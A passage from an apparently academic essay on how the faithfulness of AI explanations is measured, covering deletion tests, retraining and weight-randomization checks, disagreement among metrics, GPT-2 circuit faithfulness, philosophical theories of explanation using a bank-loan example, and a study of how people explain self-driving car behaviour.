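The main technical fault of all these measures is that deleting part of an input can produce something unlike anything the model saw in training. The invented loan models avoid this because each problem in an application is either present or absent, and an applicant without missed payments is ordinary. Real inputs are seldom this simple. A lender's model may need a number for total debt, so a researcher who removes the real figure has to enter another. Entering zero for an applicant who pays £900 a month on her loans describes a person who cannot exist. A photograph with hundreds of grey pixels and a review with its key words cut out are just as unlike the training data.

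Training did not prepare the model to handle such inputs sensibly. When its score falls, the researcher can't tell whether the model lost information it was using or the score fell because the input was unusual.

In the benchmark *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) scored attribution methods on a standard image classifier and included maps of random numbers for comparison. When they deleted the most important pixels first, a widely used method called GradCAM scored 0.628 and the random maps scored 0.599. Deleting pixels almost anywhere had ruined the image, so a high score was little evidence that a map was faithful.

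Subtracting one deletion curve from the other (most-important-first and least-important-first) reduced the problem, because damage that occurs regardless of deletion order mostly cancels out. Random maps then scored 0.008 and GradCAM scored 0.424.

The ranking of explanation methods also depends on what replaces a deleted pixel. Tomsett and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset and random colours. A method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient ranked first with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. One reason is that painting an outline in a uniform colour changes its contrast but doesn't remove it, so the classifier can still use its shape. Tomsett and colleagues cite advice to choose replacements that keep images close to the training data, but add that nobody can know in advance which replacements will do so.

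### Retraining the model and randomizing its weights

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the researcher produces an explanation for every training image, deletes the pixels each explanation ranks highest, and trains a new model of the same design on the altered images. If the explanations found the pixels that matter, the new model should be much less accurate than the old one.

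The new model has seen damaged images in training, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains its errors. But ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it grades a method as a whole, not any single explanation. It also tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a bank's model relies on missed payments, and the applicants' records also contain late fees, which nearly always accompany them. A model retrained without the missed payments could learn to use the fees and lose hardly any accuracy. ROAR would then count against an explanation that correctly identified missed payments as what the original model relied on.

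In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a model's weights with random numbers, rather than deleting anything, and then produces the explanation again. The weights, also called parameters, contain everything the model has learned, so if the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Subhash and colleagues describe three versions: randomizing all the weights at once, randomizing one layer of the network at a time, and randomizing layers cumulatively from the output backwards. A companion test compares the model with one trained on shuffled labels, which has learned nothing true about the images.

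In the shuffled-label test, GradCAM's maps changed a lot, as they should. Maps from some other methods, including integrated gradients, remained ambiguous enough to mislead someone who didn't know the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some methods act partly as edge detectors, tracing outlines in the picture regardless of what the model has learned.

A method can fail this check, but passing it does not prove the method faithful. An explanation that listed the model's least important inputs as its most important would also pass, because it would change when the weights did.

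### How much the measures disagree

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their methods from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners and tests give consistent results. They trained one classifier on small images in ten categories and used four attribution methods to explain its outputs on 10,000 test images. They also included an edge detector, which does not use the classifier.

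They first asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on different images. Their statistic is 1 if the ranking is always the same and 0 if it is random, and values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was unusually steady. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will explain the next image better than another method does.

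Different measures also disagreed. One measure correlates each pixel's attribution score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Across images, the correlation between this measure and the most-important-first deletion score ranged from 0.34 for one method to 0.00 for SHAP. Deleting the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. Even two versions of the same deletion measure, one using average colours and the other random colours, had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

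SHAP maps that did well on one deletion score tended to do badly on the other. A large drop in the model's score is good when the most important pixels go first and bad when the least important go first, so the correlation of 0.77 between the two deletion scores means that they disagreed. Perhaps the model's score drops easily for some images, whichever pixels change.

Tomsett and colleagues tested a single small classifier, and they present their results as an illustration that the measures can be unreliable. M4 is broader, covering nine image models and several language models. Li and colleagues calculated correlations between five measures across combinations of models and explanation methods, and found almost none between most-important-first deletion and infidelity (−0.06). On the standard classifier, GradCAM scored best on the gap between the two deletion curves, integrated gradients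 on most-important-first deletion, and SmoothGrad on infidelity.

Some of M4's measures did agree. A consensus score had a correlation of 0.58 with the gap between the deletion curves and −0.59 with infidelity, and the negative correlation also indicates agreement because lower infidelity is better. To calculate the consensus score, the researchers explain many models' predictions for the same image, average the explanations, and measure how close each one is to the average. But this assumes that models trained for the same task use the same evidence. If one model had learned an unusual shortcut, a faithful explanation of that model would get a low score, even though it would be the explanation people most need to see.

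*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports a still larger comparison of 17 explanation methods, using 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. For three methods, including a version of SHAP, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases. For four others, the measures' rankings were significantly more consistent than chance in only about 27% of cases. How much the measures disagreed depended little on the model or dataset.

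Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting both a method's average rank and how widely its ranks vary. That makes it harder for a developer to pick only the measure on which a new method scores best. But agreement between measures doesn't show that they are right. The three measures of simplicity agreed almost perfectly, and Klein and colleagues think they were wrong in the same way. All three treat every pixel separately, so they rated a few scattered dots as simpler than one compact patch.

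A more direct way to check the measures is to build a case where the right explanation is known. *M4* painted patches onto images and reversed their labels, so that a model could only get the labels right by using the patches. All three methods tested on the standard classifier found the patches almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998, while random maps scored about 0.08. *XAI-Units* (2025) similarly tests attribution methods on models whose internal mechanisms are known.

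Such tests expose methods that don't work at all, but they may not show which of several reasonable methods is best for an ordinary model. Tomsett and colleagues also tried building known explanations into models, but they had to use models so simple that the results didn't carry over to more complex ones.

### Circuits

The measures so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Some researchers instead look for a circuit, a part of the network that they believe performs a particular task. To score a circuit's faithfulness, they switch off the rest of the network and measure how much of the model's behaviour on that task remains.

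Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. Wang and colleagues had identified it as the part that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, here "Mary". Before it chooses a word, the model gives every candidate a number called a logit, and higher numbers make a word more likely. The faithfulness score compares the circuit's preference for the right name with the full model's:

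circuit faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name) / (full model's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name)

At 100%, the circuit separates the names exactly as strongly as the full model does. Below 0%, it favours the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable ways of switching off the rest of the network could push the score above 100% or below 0%. It changed when they cut connections between components instead of removing whole components, and when they replaced a component's activity with its activity on one other sentence instead of an average over many. It also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before or after calculating the percentage. A few individual sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100%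 can hide large errors in both directions.

Researchers used a tiny model to show why there may be no single correct faithfulness score. The model reports the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, and they knew exactly how it worked because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. One of its connections carries useful information only about the position of each character. That information is the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activity with its activity on another input does no harm, and by that test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the activity to zero destroys the information, so by that test it does belong.

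Earlier researchers judged three automatic search methods against the circuit defined by setting activity to zero, and all three seemed to miss parts of it. But the methods searched by replacing activity with activity from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit the same way, and had all three methods test individual connections, the methods recovered it perfectly.

In GPT-2, replacing activity with an average preserves the information that all the test sentences share, including that a name should come next. Setting the activity to zero removes this information too. Researchers have to decide whether the task includes working out that a name should come next, because that determines which circuit is correct.

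### What a measure has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about attributions and rationales. They show that eight well-known measures have the same structure, and that each results from three choices. The researcher chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols:

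faithfulness of e = A over ω of ℓ(ω)

Here e is the explanation, ω is one comparison drawn from the chosen set, ℓ is the rule that assesses the model's response to that comparison, and A is the method for combining the assessments. The table applies this to the main measures described above and to faithfulness correlation, which tests groups of inputs instead of single inputs.

| Measure | Altered inputs | Response that counts in the explanation's favour | How results combine |
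|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Score stays high | Single comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Score falls | Single comparison |
| Deletion curve | Top-ranked inputs deleted in growing numbers | Score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Changes drawn at random | Score changes by the predicted amount | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of inputs replaced | Score falls more for groups with higher attributions | Correlation |

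The framework covers only tests that change a fixed model's input. It excludes ROAR and the tests of circuits because both change the model.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank a different explanation of the same output first. Their invented model has four inputs, and adding an input never lowers its score, so the result doesn't depend on erratic behaviour. They compare three sets of attribution scores. The first matches the effect of deleting each input alone, which gives it a perfect infidelity of 0, but it comes last on the other two measures. The second scores best on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness.

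Shanklin and colleagues think that neither different ideas of faithfulness nor different errors in measuring the same thing explain this disagreement well. The measures share an idea of accuracy, because all of them compare what an explanation claims with the model's behaviour. Yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness would still disagree about the second bank's model if every score in the calculation were exact.

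Their own account is that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and attributions and rationales don't make one by themselves. A credit refusal letter that cites "missed payments" might mean that the refusal depended on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to cause it, which sufficiency tests. A list of attribution scores might predict what will happen if each input changes, or it might only rank the inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would decide what an explanation claims by what readers take it to mean. Shanklin and colleagues look more broadly at how the explanation is used, including any rules that govern it, and work through the case of credit refusals.

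This account is convincing about sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test different claims, but it explains less of what Tomsett and colleagues found. Nobody who publishes a heat map intends a claim about grey pixels rather than randomly coloured ones, so a ranking that depends on the replacement colour looks more like measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues say that the choice of replacement values could either change the claim being tested or introduce measurement error. In lending, this choice can matter a great deal, because comparing an applicant with one who barely qualified may give different reasons from comparing her with an ideal one.

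### Are some measures simply bad?

Other researchers are harsher. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which judged some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Good evidence supports this kind of verdict. A deletion score that hardly separates GradCAM from random numbers is a weak test, whatever claim it was meant to check. A score that ranks methods in a different order for each image is also a weak test for users who want to know which explanation of the next image to trust.

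The edge detector's success is harder to interpret, because an explanation produced without looking at the model can still be partly true of it. The detector's maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and changing those areas often makes little difference to the classifier. But the edge detector would fail the test with randomized weights, because its map would stay exactly the same, so nobody should rely on it for the next model. These different results don't make either measure defective, because the deletion score is for evaluating an individual map and the randomization test is for evaluating the method that made it.

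We can call a measure bad only if we know what it was meant to measure. Sufficiency is a reasonable test of whether the cited reasons could support the decision, but not of what an applicant should change. Noise is a separate problem, which better replacement values or more test images might reduce without changing the measure's purpose.

Azzolin and colleagues go further in a 2025 paper on graph neural networks, models whose inputs are sets of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. They suggest, as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal" for such models. But faithfulness can be worth checking even if developers would be unwise to maximize it. For example, a chemist who asks which atoms a prediction depended on still needs a true answer. Azzolin and colleagues also recommend setting the parameters of faithfulness measures to suit the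 task, which would make little sense if the measures had no use.

### What "objective" can mean here

People who call faithfulness the objective standard are partly right. Once a researcher has chosen the comparisons, the assessment rule and the way of combining results, the score depends on the model and the explanation and, unlike a plausibility rating, can't be changed by anyone's opinion. The need to make these choices also doesn't make all explanations equally good. The first bank's false reason failed on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and random maps did much worse than real methods on most of M4's measures.

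But the definition of faithfulness doesn't settle those choices. Subhash and colleagues sort many measures by whether they penalize an explanation for leaving out inputs that matter or for including inputs that don't. They argue that different users can tolerate different errors. A loan applicant needs a list of inputs with no false entries, because she may spend months acting on it. A scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept some false entries, which she can weed out herself, but doesn't want to miss a real interaction. Each could reasonably prefer an explanation that the other rejects, even though both want it to be true of the model.

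A report that one explanation is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it states what the explanation was supposed to claim and which changes to the input tested that claim. The second bank could cite sufficiency to call its letter about missed payments more faithful, or cite comprehensiveness to call its letter about debt more faithful. Both statements would be correct, but the applicant could learn how to get the loan only from the letter about debt.

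## Philosophical accounts of explanation and the choice of causes

The second bank could truthfully give either missed payments or debt as the reason for its refusal. To choose between the two letters, it has to decide what an explanation of a refusal should tell the applicant. Philosophers of science were debating what explanations should contain long before AI models needed explaining, and the first bank's letter to its applicant would be quite different depending on which of their main accounts it followed.

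### Laws, processes and causal histories

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as a logical deduction. The event being explained must follow from premises that state general laws and the particular conditions in which they applied. The deduction must depend on the laws, and all the premises must be testable and true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, this work and the reactions to it have shaped nearly all later discussion.

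For the refused loan, the laws would be the model's scoring rule and the bank's rule of refusing everyone who scores 50 or more. The conditions are that the applicant has missed payments and has high debt. It follows that she scores 70 and that the bank refuses her. A letter that mentions only missed payments leaves out part of the deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim make the same complaint about saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. They think a fully adequate explanation could have been used to predict the event, and tests of simulatability apply much the same idea to AI models.

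But a deduction can meet all these conditions and still cite something irrelevant. The bank refuses everyone who has missed payments, high debt and a short time in the job. The applicant has all three, so her refusal follows, even if her time in the job made no difference. If the bank states no other rule, the deduction fails without the premise about her job. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who takes birth control pills. It is true that nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant, and it follows that he won't, but the pills are not the reason.

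Salmon wanted explanations to describe the actual causal process. According to Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, Salmon's 1984 book defines a causal process as one that can carry a mark. For example, a scratch on a moving car stays with the car, whereas the car's shadow can't be scratched. On this theory, explaining an event means showing where it fits in the network of causal processes and their interactions. Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) describes the conception of explanation that Salmon called "ontic" as the view that the explanation is the state of affairs itself, which people can only report in words.

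Here the state of affairs would be the electrical activity in the bank's computers. Salmon's account would therefore distinguish the model that adds up points from the eight-row table that gives the same scores. The account handles irrelevant factors less well, because when the bank uses the table, looking up the applicant's time in the job is part of the actual process even though it never affects her score. Hitchcock also argues in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* that Salmon's network of processes has trouble with irrelevant factors.

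Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which is all the earlier events on which it depended, directly or through other events. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause a crash. These have causes too, so the full history includes the driver's upbringing and the availability of petrol. The history of the refusal includes the missed payments and the debt, but also the bank's decision to set its limit at 50, the past borrowers whose records trained the model, and whatever made the applicant miss her payments.

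Lewis accepts nearly any true information about an event's causal history as explanatory, including negative information. Someone who suspects a plot because a CIA man was present when a ruler dropped dead learns something about how the death came about when he is told that it was just coincidence. In the same way, the bank explains something when it tells the applicant that her four months in the job made no difference. Hempel's deductions are one way to give such information, but Lewis denies that they give the ideal amount. He compares explanatory information to treasure scattered over the seabed by a shipwreck, since nobody will find all of it but each coin is worth having.

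James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to interventions, which change one factor and nothing else except what that factor affects. An explanation should let us answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Changing either the applicant's debt or her payment record would have got her the loan, so both count as reasons, but her time in the job does not, even when the bank uses the table.

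Counterfactual explanations of AI models apply the same idea, but Páez objects that they show how to change an output without showing why it changes. Suppose a bank rejects only applicants who have both debt and missed payments. An applicant who knows only that clearing her debt would have got her the loan can't tell that the bank would lend to a neighbour who has debt but has missed no payments.

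### Explanations as answers to questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the person who asks. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and three things determine which question someone has asked:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact the person asks about. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer. Someone who answers "because A" claims that P is true, that the other alternatives in X are false and that A is true, and offers A as a reason of the requested kind.

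The same question can be asked with different relevance relations. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want a mechanistic answer, that the heart pumps it, or a teleological one, that the body's tissues need oxygen. Van Fraassen's R therefore also specifies which kind of explanation is wanted. The applicant's friend gives a teleological answer by saying that the bank wanted to be sure of getting its money back.

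Van Fraassen then grades answers by how probable they are, by how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and by whether a better answer makes them irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If Janet applied in history and was rejected, her choice of department is a better answer than her sex, because her sex makes no further difference to her estimated chances once we know the department.

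Kitcher and Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that this theory allows too much. As Lloyd and Anderson report the argument, a questioner could choose astral influence as the relevance relation and then explain the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the planets. Without limits on the relevance relation R, almost anything could explain almost anything. If an applicant asked for an astrological reason, a bank could explain its refusal by her star sign.

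Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen does limit R, because he requires a factor to be scientifically relevant before the context can select it. He would therefore reject the question about the planets. Kitcher and Salmon think that such limits would commit him to more objectivity than his philosophy of science allows. That is a problem for van Fraassen's wider views, but a bank can still accept the limits. It can test whether factors such as the star sign affect the score, and may choose only among those that do.

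### Refused rather than what?

Suppose the first bank keeps the same model but adds a third outcome. It now approves applicants who score below 30, sends those who score from 30 to 49 to a loan officer for review, and refuses those who score 50 or more.

| Applicant's problems | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither missed payments nor high debt | 10 | Approve |
| High debt only | 20 | Approve |
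| Missed payments only | 40 | Review |
| Both | 70 | Refuse |

An applicant with both debt and missed payments asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her. The right answer is her missed payments, because without them the bank would have approved her despite her debt. Clearing the debt would only have got her a review.

Her brother asks why the bank refused her rather than sending her to review. The right answer is now her debt. Everyone the bank sends to review has missed payments too, so her missed payments can't explain why the bank treated her differently.

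Lewis's general rule is that an answer to a "rather than" question should leave out whatever would also have been part of the alternative's causal history. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have caused a visit to any of the others, so the answer omits it.

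A contrastive question differs from a request for a counterfactual explanation, though researchers in explainable AI sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that the answer to "why this rather than that?" is a fact, whereas the answer to "what would have brought about that instead?" is a hypothetical change. In the example, the answer to the brother's question is that she has high debt. The matching counterfactual is that she would have had a review if her debt had been lower.

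Not everyone thinks contrasts are essential. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question should be equivalent. Perhaps we could include the contrast in the fact being explained, and ask why the bank refused the applicant and did not send her to review. That would change how we describe the two questions, but she and her brother would still need different answers.

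### The argument from selection

These accounts provide the materials for an argument that faithfulness is not enough:

1. Any output has many true causes.
2. An explanation must select among them.
3. Accuracy does not settle the selection.
4. So faithfulness cannot by itself rank all accurate explanations.

A model's output nearly always has many causes. If we count only inputs, an exception would be a loan model that refused everyone with missed payments and looked at nothing else. (An illness that made someone miss payments would also be a cause of the refusal, but an explanation of the model needn't mention it.) With more inputs, causes multiply quickly, and there is no single correct way to count them. Lewis notes that a tyre's baldness consists of the baldness of its inner and outer halves. Similarly, a bank could treat "missed payments" as one cause or list every month in which the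 applicant failed to pay.

Some models can be explained without selecting among causes. The first bank could send the applicant its scoring rule, which fits in a few lines, and she could work out the answer to any question she liked. This wouldn't work for a model with millions of parameters. Lewis calls the whole truth about an event's causal history "the whole explanation", and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey it. A complete printout of the parameters would leave the applicant to do the selecting herself. So selection is necessary because readers can take in only so much, and this limit isn't part of the definition of faithfulness.

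Most of the dispute is about whether accuracy determines which cause to cite. A defender of faithfulness can propose a rule of citing the cause with the largest effect. This is a reasonable default when nobody has said what they want to know, and it often gives the right answer, as it does for the applicant's question about approval. But her missed payments have the larger effect on her score, whether measured by SHAP or by the points she would save without them, so the rule would also give her brother missed payments as the answer, which is wrong. The rule also needs a definition of "largest", because at the second bank missed payments had the larger effect alone, while debt had the larger effect when removed.

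A better reply for the defender is that accuracy determines which cause to cite once someone has asked a definite question. Only the debt answers the brother's question, and the bank can establish this by testing its model. I think this is correct, and a good reason not to treat the choice of causes as a matter of taste. But the defender must then give up the claim that faithfulness is enough, because examining the model could not reveal which question the brother was asking.

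A question with a definite contrast may still have more than one answer. Under the bank's original policy, with no reviews, the missed payments and the debt each explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her. Van Fraassen's relevance relation is then needed to narrow the answers, for instance to reasons she can do something about.

The conclusion follows for any model too large to describe in full, but it is modest. Faithfulness still ranks every true explanation above the false sentence about the applicant's job, and it can rank some true explanations against each other. "Missed payments and high debt" contains everything in "missed payments" and adds something true. Lewis agrees that more correct information is better, other things being equal, but often they aren't. He lists seven ways an act of explaining can go wrong, and only one is that the information is false.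 The information may also be too slight, a lucky guess, already known to the hearer, an answer to the wrong question or too jumbled to take in, or it may leave the hearer's existing mistakes uncorrected.

### The case for studying the audience

If the right selection depends on people's questions, researchers need to know what people ask. Tim Miller argued this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and urged AI researchers to use what philosophers and social scientists had already learned about how people request, select and judge explanations. He and two co-authors had earlier compared the field to an asylum run by its inmates because, they said, researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users.

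His view of human explanations as selective, contrastive and social closely fits the argument from selection. In conversation, a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. An applicant who knows that she has missed payments learns little from a letter that cites them, but she may not know that her debt counts as high.

Psychological research can show what question someone is likely to be asking, but not which answer is true of the model. It also doesn't follow that people ought to select certain causes because they habitually do. If applicants and loan officers expect to hear about time in a job, the bank has a reason to mention it, but only to say that it made no difference. Páez thinks Miller's approach has been fruitful but warns that pragmatic theories of explanation tend to describe how people use the word "explanation" without asking what should count as one.

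Páez thinks researchers should stop trying to fit AI into philosophers' theories of explanation and aim for understanding instead. He argues that scientific explanations must be true, and that this condition is impossible to meet for many opaque models because nobody can trace a particular decision through a deep network's layers. He also thinks the audiences differ, since a physics student can hope to master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. Whether people should trust a decision also depends partly on their goals and on how much risk they can accept, which no account of the model can determine.

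*Axe the X in XAI* treats understanding as success in using what one knows, for example to predict what would happen in other circumstances, to repair a system or even to game it, rather than as a feeling of having understood. A student who has memorized that carbon dioxide causes global warming knows the cause. To understand the warming, the student also has to grasp how carbon dioxide produces it, as someone with a model of the climate can. An applicant who can only repeat the word "debt" is in a similar position. She understands the bank's model better if she can work out what the bank would do after she cleared the debt, or with her neighbour's application, and the bank can check this by asking her.

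Páez recommends explaining an opaque model with a simpler one, such as a short decision tree. The simple model should match the original well enough for its purpose, come with clear information about where it fails, and be understandable to its intended users. He also says that such models must be as faithful to the original as possible, and he warns against tailoring them to users' preferences and expectations.

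Páez's argument that true explanations are impossible is less convincing. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity doesn't make anything unexplainable, and that Hempel's deductions would work for a neural network if the premises listed all its weights. Páez answers that such a list is not a law of nature, because it describes one artefact and has no general form. That seems right, but it is an objection to Hempel's theory as much as to the explanation. Páez also claims that nobody can verify a network's weights. Outsiders often can't, but a developer with the model's files can read them.

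Páez shows only that we cannot give a full account that a person could follow. By Lewis's standards, we cannot give one for a car crash either, yet people still explain crashes truthfully by describing part of what caused them. A bank with a very large model may likewise be able to establish that lower debt would have changed its decision, and say so, without tracing the whole computation. This criticism does not affect Páez's point about audiences.

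### Why usefulness cannot replace truth

None of this permits the bank to send a false letter because the applicant would find it helpful. Lewis imagines someone who things that a good explanation of any current event must reveal the doings of the CIA. We should tell him whether the CIA was involved. Lewis sees merit in "addressing the right question", but he doesn't count pleasing the man with a false story as even a small merit outweighed by its falsehood.

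Hempel and Oppenheim are just as strict. They considered requiring only that an explanation's premises be well supported by the available evidence, but rejected this. If later evidence shows a premise to be false, they say, the account was never a correct explanation. If a careless test had led the bank to believe mistakenly that time in the job mattered, its letter would have been honest but would not have explained the refusal.

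Van Fraassen makes explanation depend heavily on context, but he doesn't defend useful falsehoods. In his theory, a direct answer is true only if the reason it gives is true, and in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the same book, he says that we don't claim to have an explanation without an acceptable theory. For him, an acceptable theory need only fit everything observable, while Salmon wants it to describe the real process behind the observations. An account of the bank's model would have to be faithful to the model's behaviour to meet van Fraassen's standard, and to its workings to meet Salmon's.

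Páez's own test would also reject the sentence about the applicant's job, because anyone who relied on it would make bad predictions. The disagreement is about approximations, and a letter that invents a reason does not approximate anything. Páez points out that an engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to distinguish such successful idealizations from deceptive ones.

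An accurate explanation can still mislead if the person giving it chooses which comparison it addresses. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because she has missed payments and lives in a certain district, and would have approved her if either had been different. The lender tells her that it refused her, rather than a neighbour with a clean record, because of her missed payments. That is accurate, but she may want to know why the lender refused her and not a colleague with the same payment record who lives in another district. The answer to that question is her address. The lender's explanation would pass a test of whether the stated reason affected the decision, and the omission would come to light only if someone asked about the colleague.

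## What people say when they explain a machine, and what they prefer to hear

Researchers can measure which causes people cite in explanations and which they like to hear about, while philosophers argue about which causes an explanation ought to cite. Gyevnar and colleagues measured both for driving. They sort explanations into explanatory modes, or kinds of answer to the question "why?" A teleological answer gives a purpose (the car stopped to let someone cross), a mechanistic answer gives a preceding cause (it ran out of petrol), and a counterfactual answer describes what would have happened in different circumstances (if nobody had been crossing, it would not have stopped). People also often answer "why?" by merely describing what happened, for instance by saying that the car stopped because it ground to a halt.

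Most methods in explainable AI trace an output back to the inputs, so they don't mention purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues suspected that people would still want explanations that do, because people often make sense of a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this habit the intentional stance. For example, we say that someone went to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. We also do this with machines, as when a driver complains that the car doesn't want to start.

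### Fourteen driving scenes

In the first of two studies, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one animation, a blue car turns right at a corner where a building blocks its view, and then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. The researchers told participants where the blue car was heading and gave them four prompts for each scene. The table shows what each prompt asked for, with a shortened answer about the pedestrians. The rated answers are the best of those the paper prints.

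| Prompt | What it asked for | An answer | Quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The car's actions | It turned right and waited at the crossing | Not rated |
| Teleological | Why the car took these actions and not others to reach its goal | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
| Mechanistic | How the scene influenced the car's actions | Two pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down | 4.78 |
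| Counterfactual | Changes to the scene that would make the car act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once | 4.33 |

In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts. Each person watched one scene and rated 13 answers about it, and every answer received five to seven ratings. They judged how much each answer concerned the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned, rated how detailed, satisfying and complete it was, and rated whether it helped them judge when to trust the car. Ratings of detail, satisfaction and completeness rose and fell together, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score. They published the answers and ratings as a dataset called HEADD, short for Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions.

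Answers to the mechanistic prompt scored 0.10 higher on quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt, and answers to the teleological prompt scored 0.09 higher. These effects are reliable but small, and answers about purposes had no advantage over answers about preceding causes. Both advantages shrank to 0.04 on trust, and the margin of error for the teleological prompt included zero. The counterfactual answers scored lower even though they were the longest, at about 25 words on average, and raters generally preferred longer answers.

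The evidence that people prefer explanations that mention purposes comes mainly from the ratings of individual answers. The more an answer seemed to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better people thought it was, and no other feature they rated predicted quality or trust so well. This held whichever prompt the writer had answered. These ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the same person rated an answer's content and its quality within a minute or so, and someone who liked an answer may have been generous about both. The teleological prompt led writers to mention purposes more but other road users less. Raters valued mentions of both, which may be why they rated these answers about the same as the mechanistic ones.

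Raters judged that 73% of the answers combined at least two modes. Although nobody had asked for purposes in the plain descriptions, 38% of them contained phrases such as "in order to", "to let" or "wait to". This count is rough, because "waited for pedestrians to cross" may mean that the car stopped to let them cross, or only that they crossed first.

Another problem is that the counterfactual prompt asked only for changes to the scene, but raters judged how well the answers explained the car's behaviour. One participant wrote that the car "could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking". This was a reasonable response to the prompt, but it scored 2.13 because it didn't explain well why the car stopped. Part of the gap between the modes may therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

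Half of the writers had read that the blue car was a "self-driving car", and the other half only that it was a "car". This made no difference to how good their answers were or how much purpose raters found in them, and the statistics favoured no difference over one too small to detect. So people seem quite ready to explain a self-driving car's behaviour as they would a driver's. But the raters' questions always described the car as self-driving, so the study doesn't show whether people accept talk of a machine's wishes as readily as talk of a person's.

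### No machine to be faithful to

The study can't establish whether the best-rated answers were faithful, because the researchers had drawn the scenes in animation software. No driving system had decided to stop at the crossing, so there was no computation for an explanation to describe accurately or inaccurately. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their participants explained behaviour they could see, and might have preferred other explanations if they had known more about a model that produced it. The study is good evidence about how people talk about cars and what they like to hear, but it can't show whether explanations by purpose are less faithful than SHAP scores or just as faithful.

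It doesn't test understanding either, as its authors also say. People are poor judges of how well they understand a machine. In a well-known 2002 experiment, Rozenblit and Keil found that people thought they understood zips and helicopters quite well, but lowered their ratings after having to explain step by step how these worked. The same seems to be true of AI. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues had 149 people check the work of a model that flags toxic comments. For each comment, LIME showed them the ten words that had counted most. Afterwards they rated their understanding of the system and took a test on it, and the correlation between rating and score was 0.01. Some questions were about the interface rather than the model, but people who understood the system should have done better on those too.

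### When a purpose is a fact about the machine

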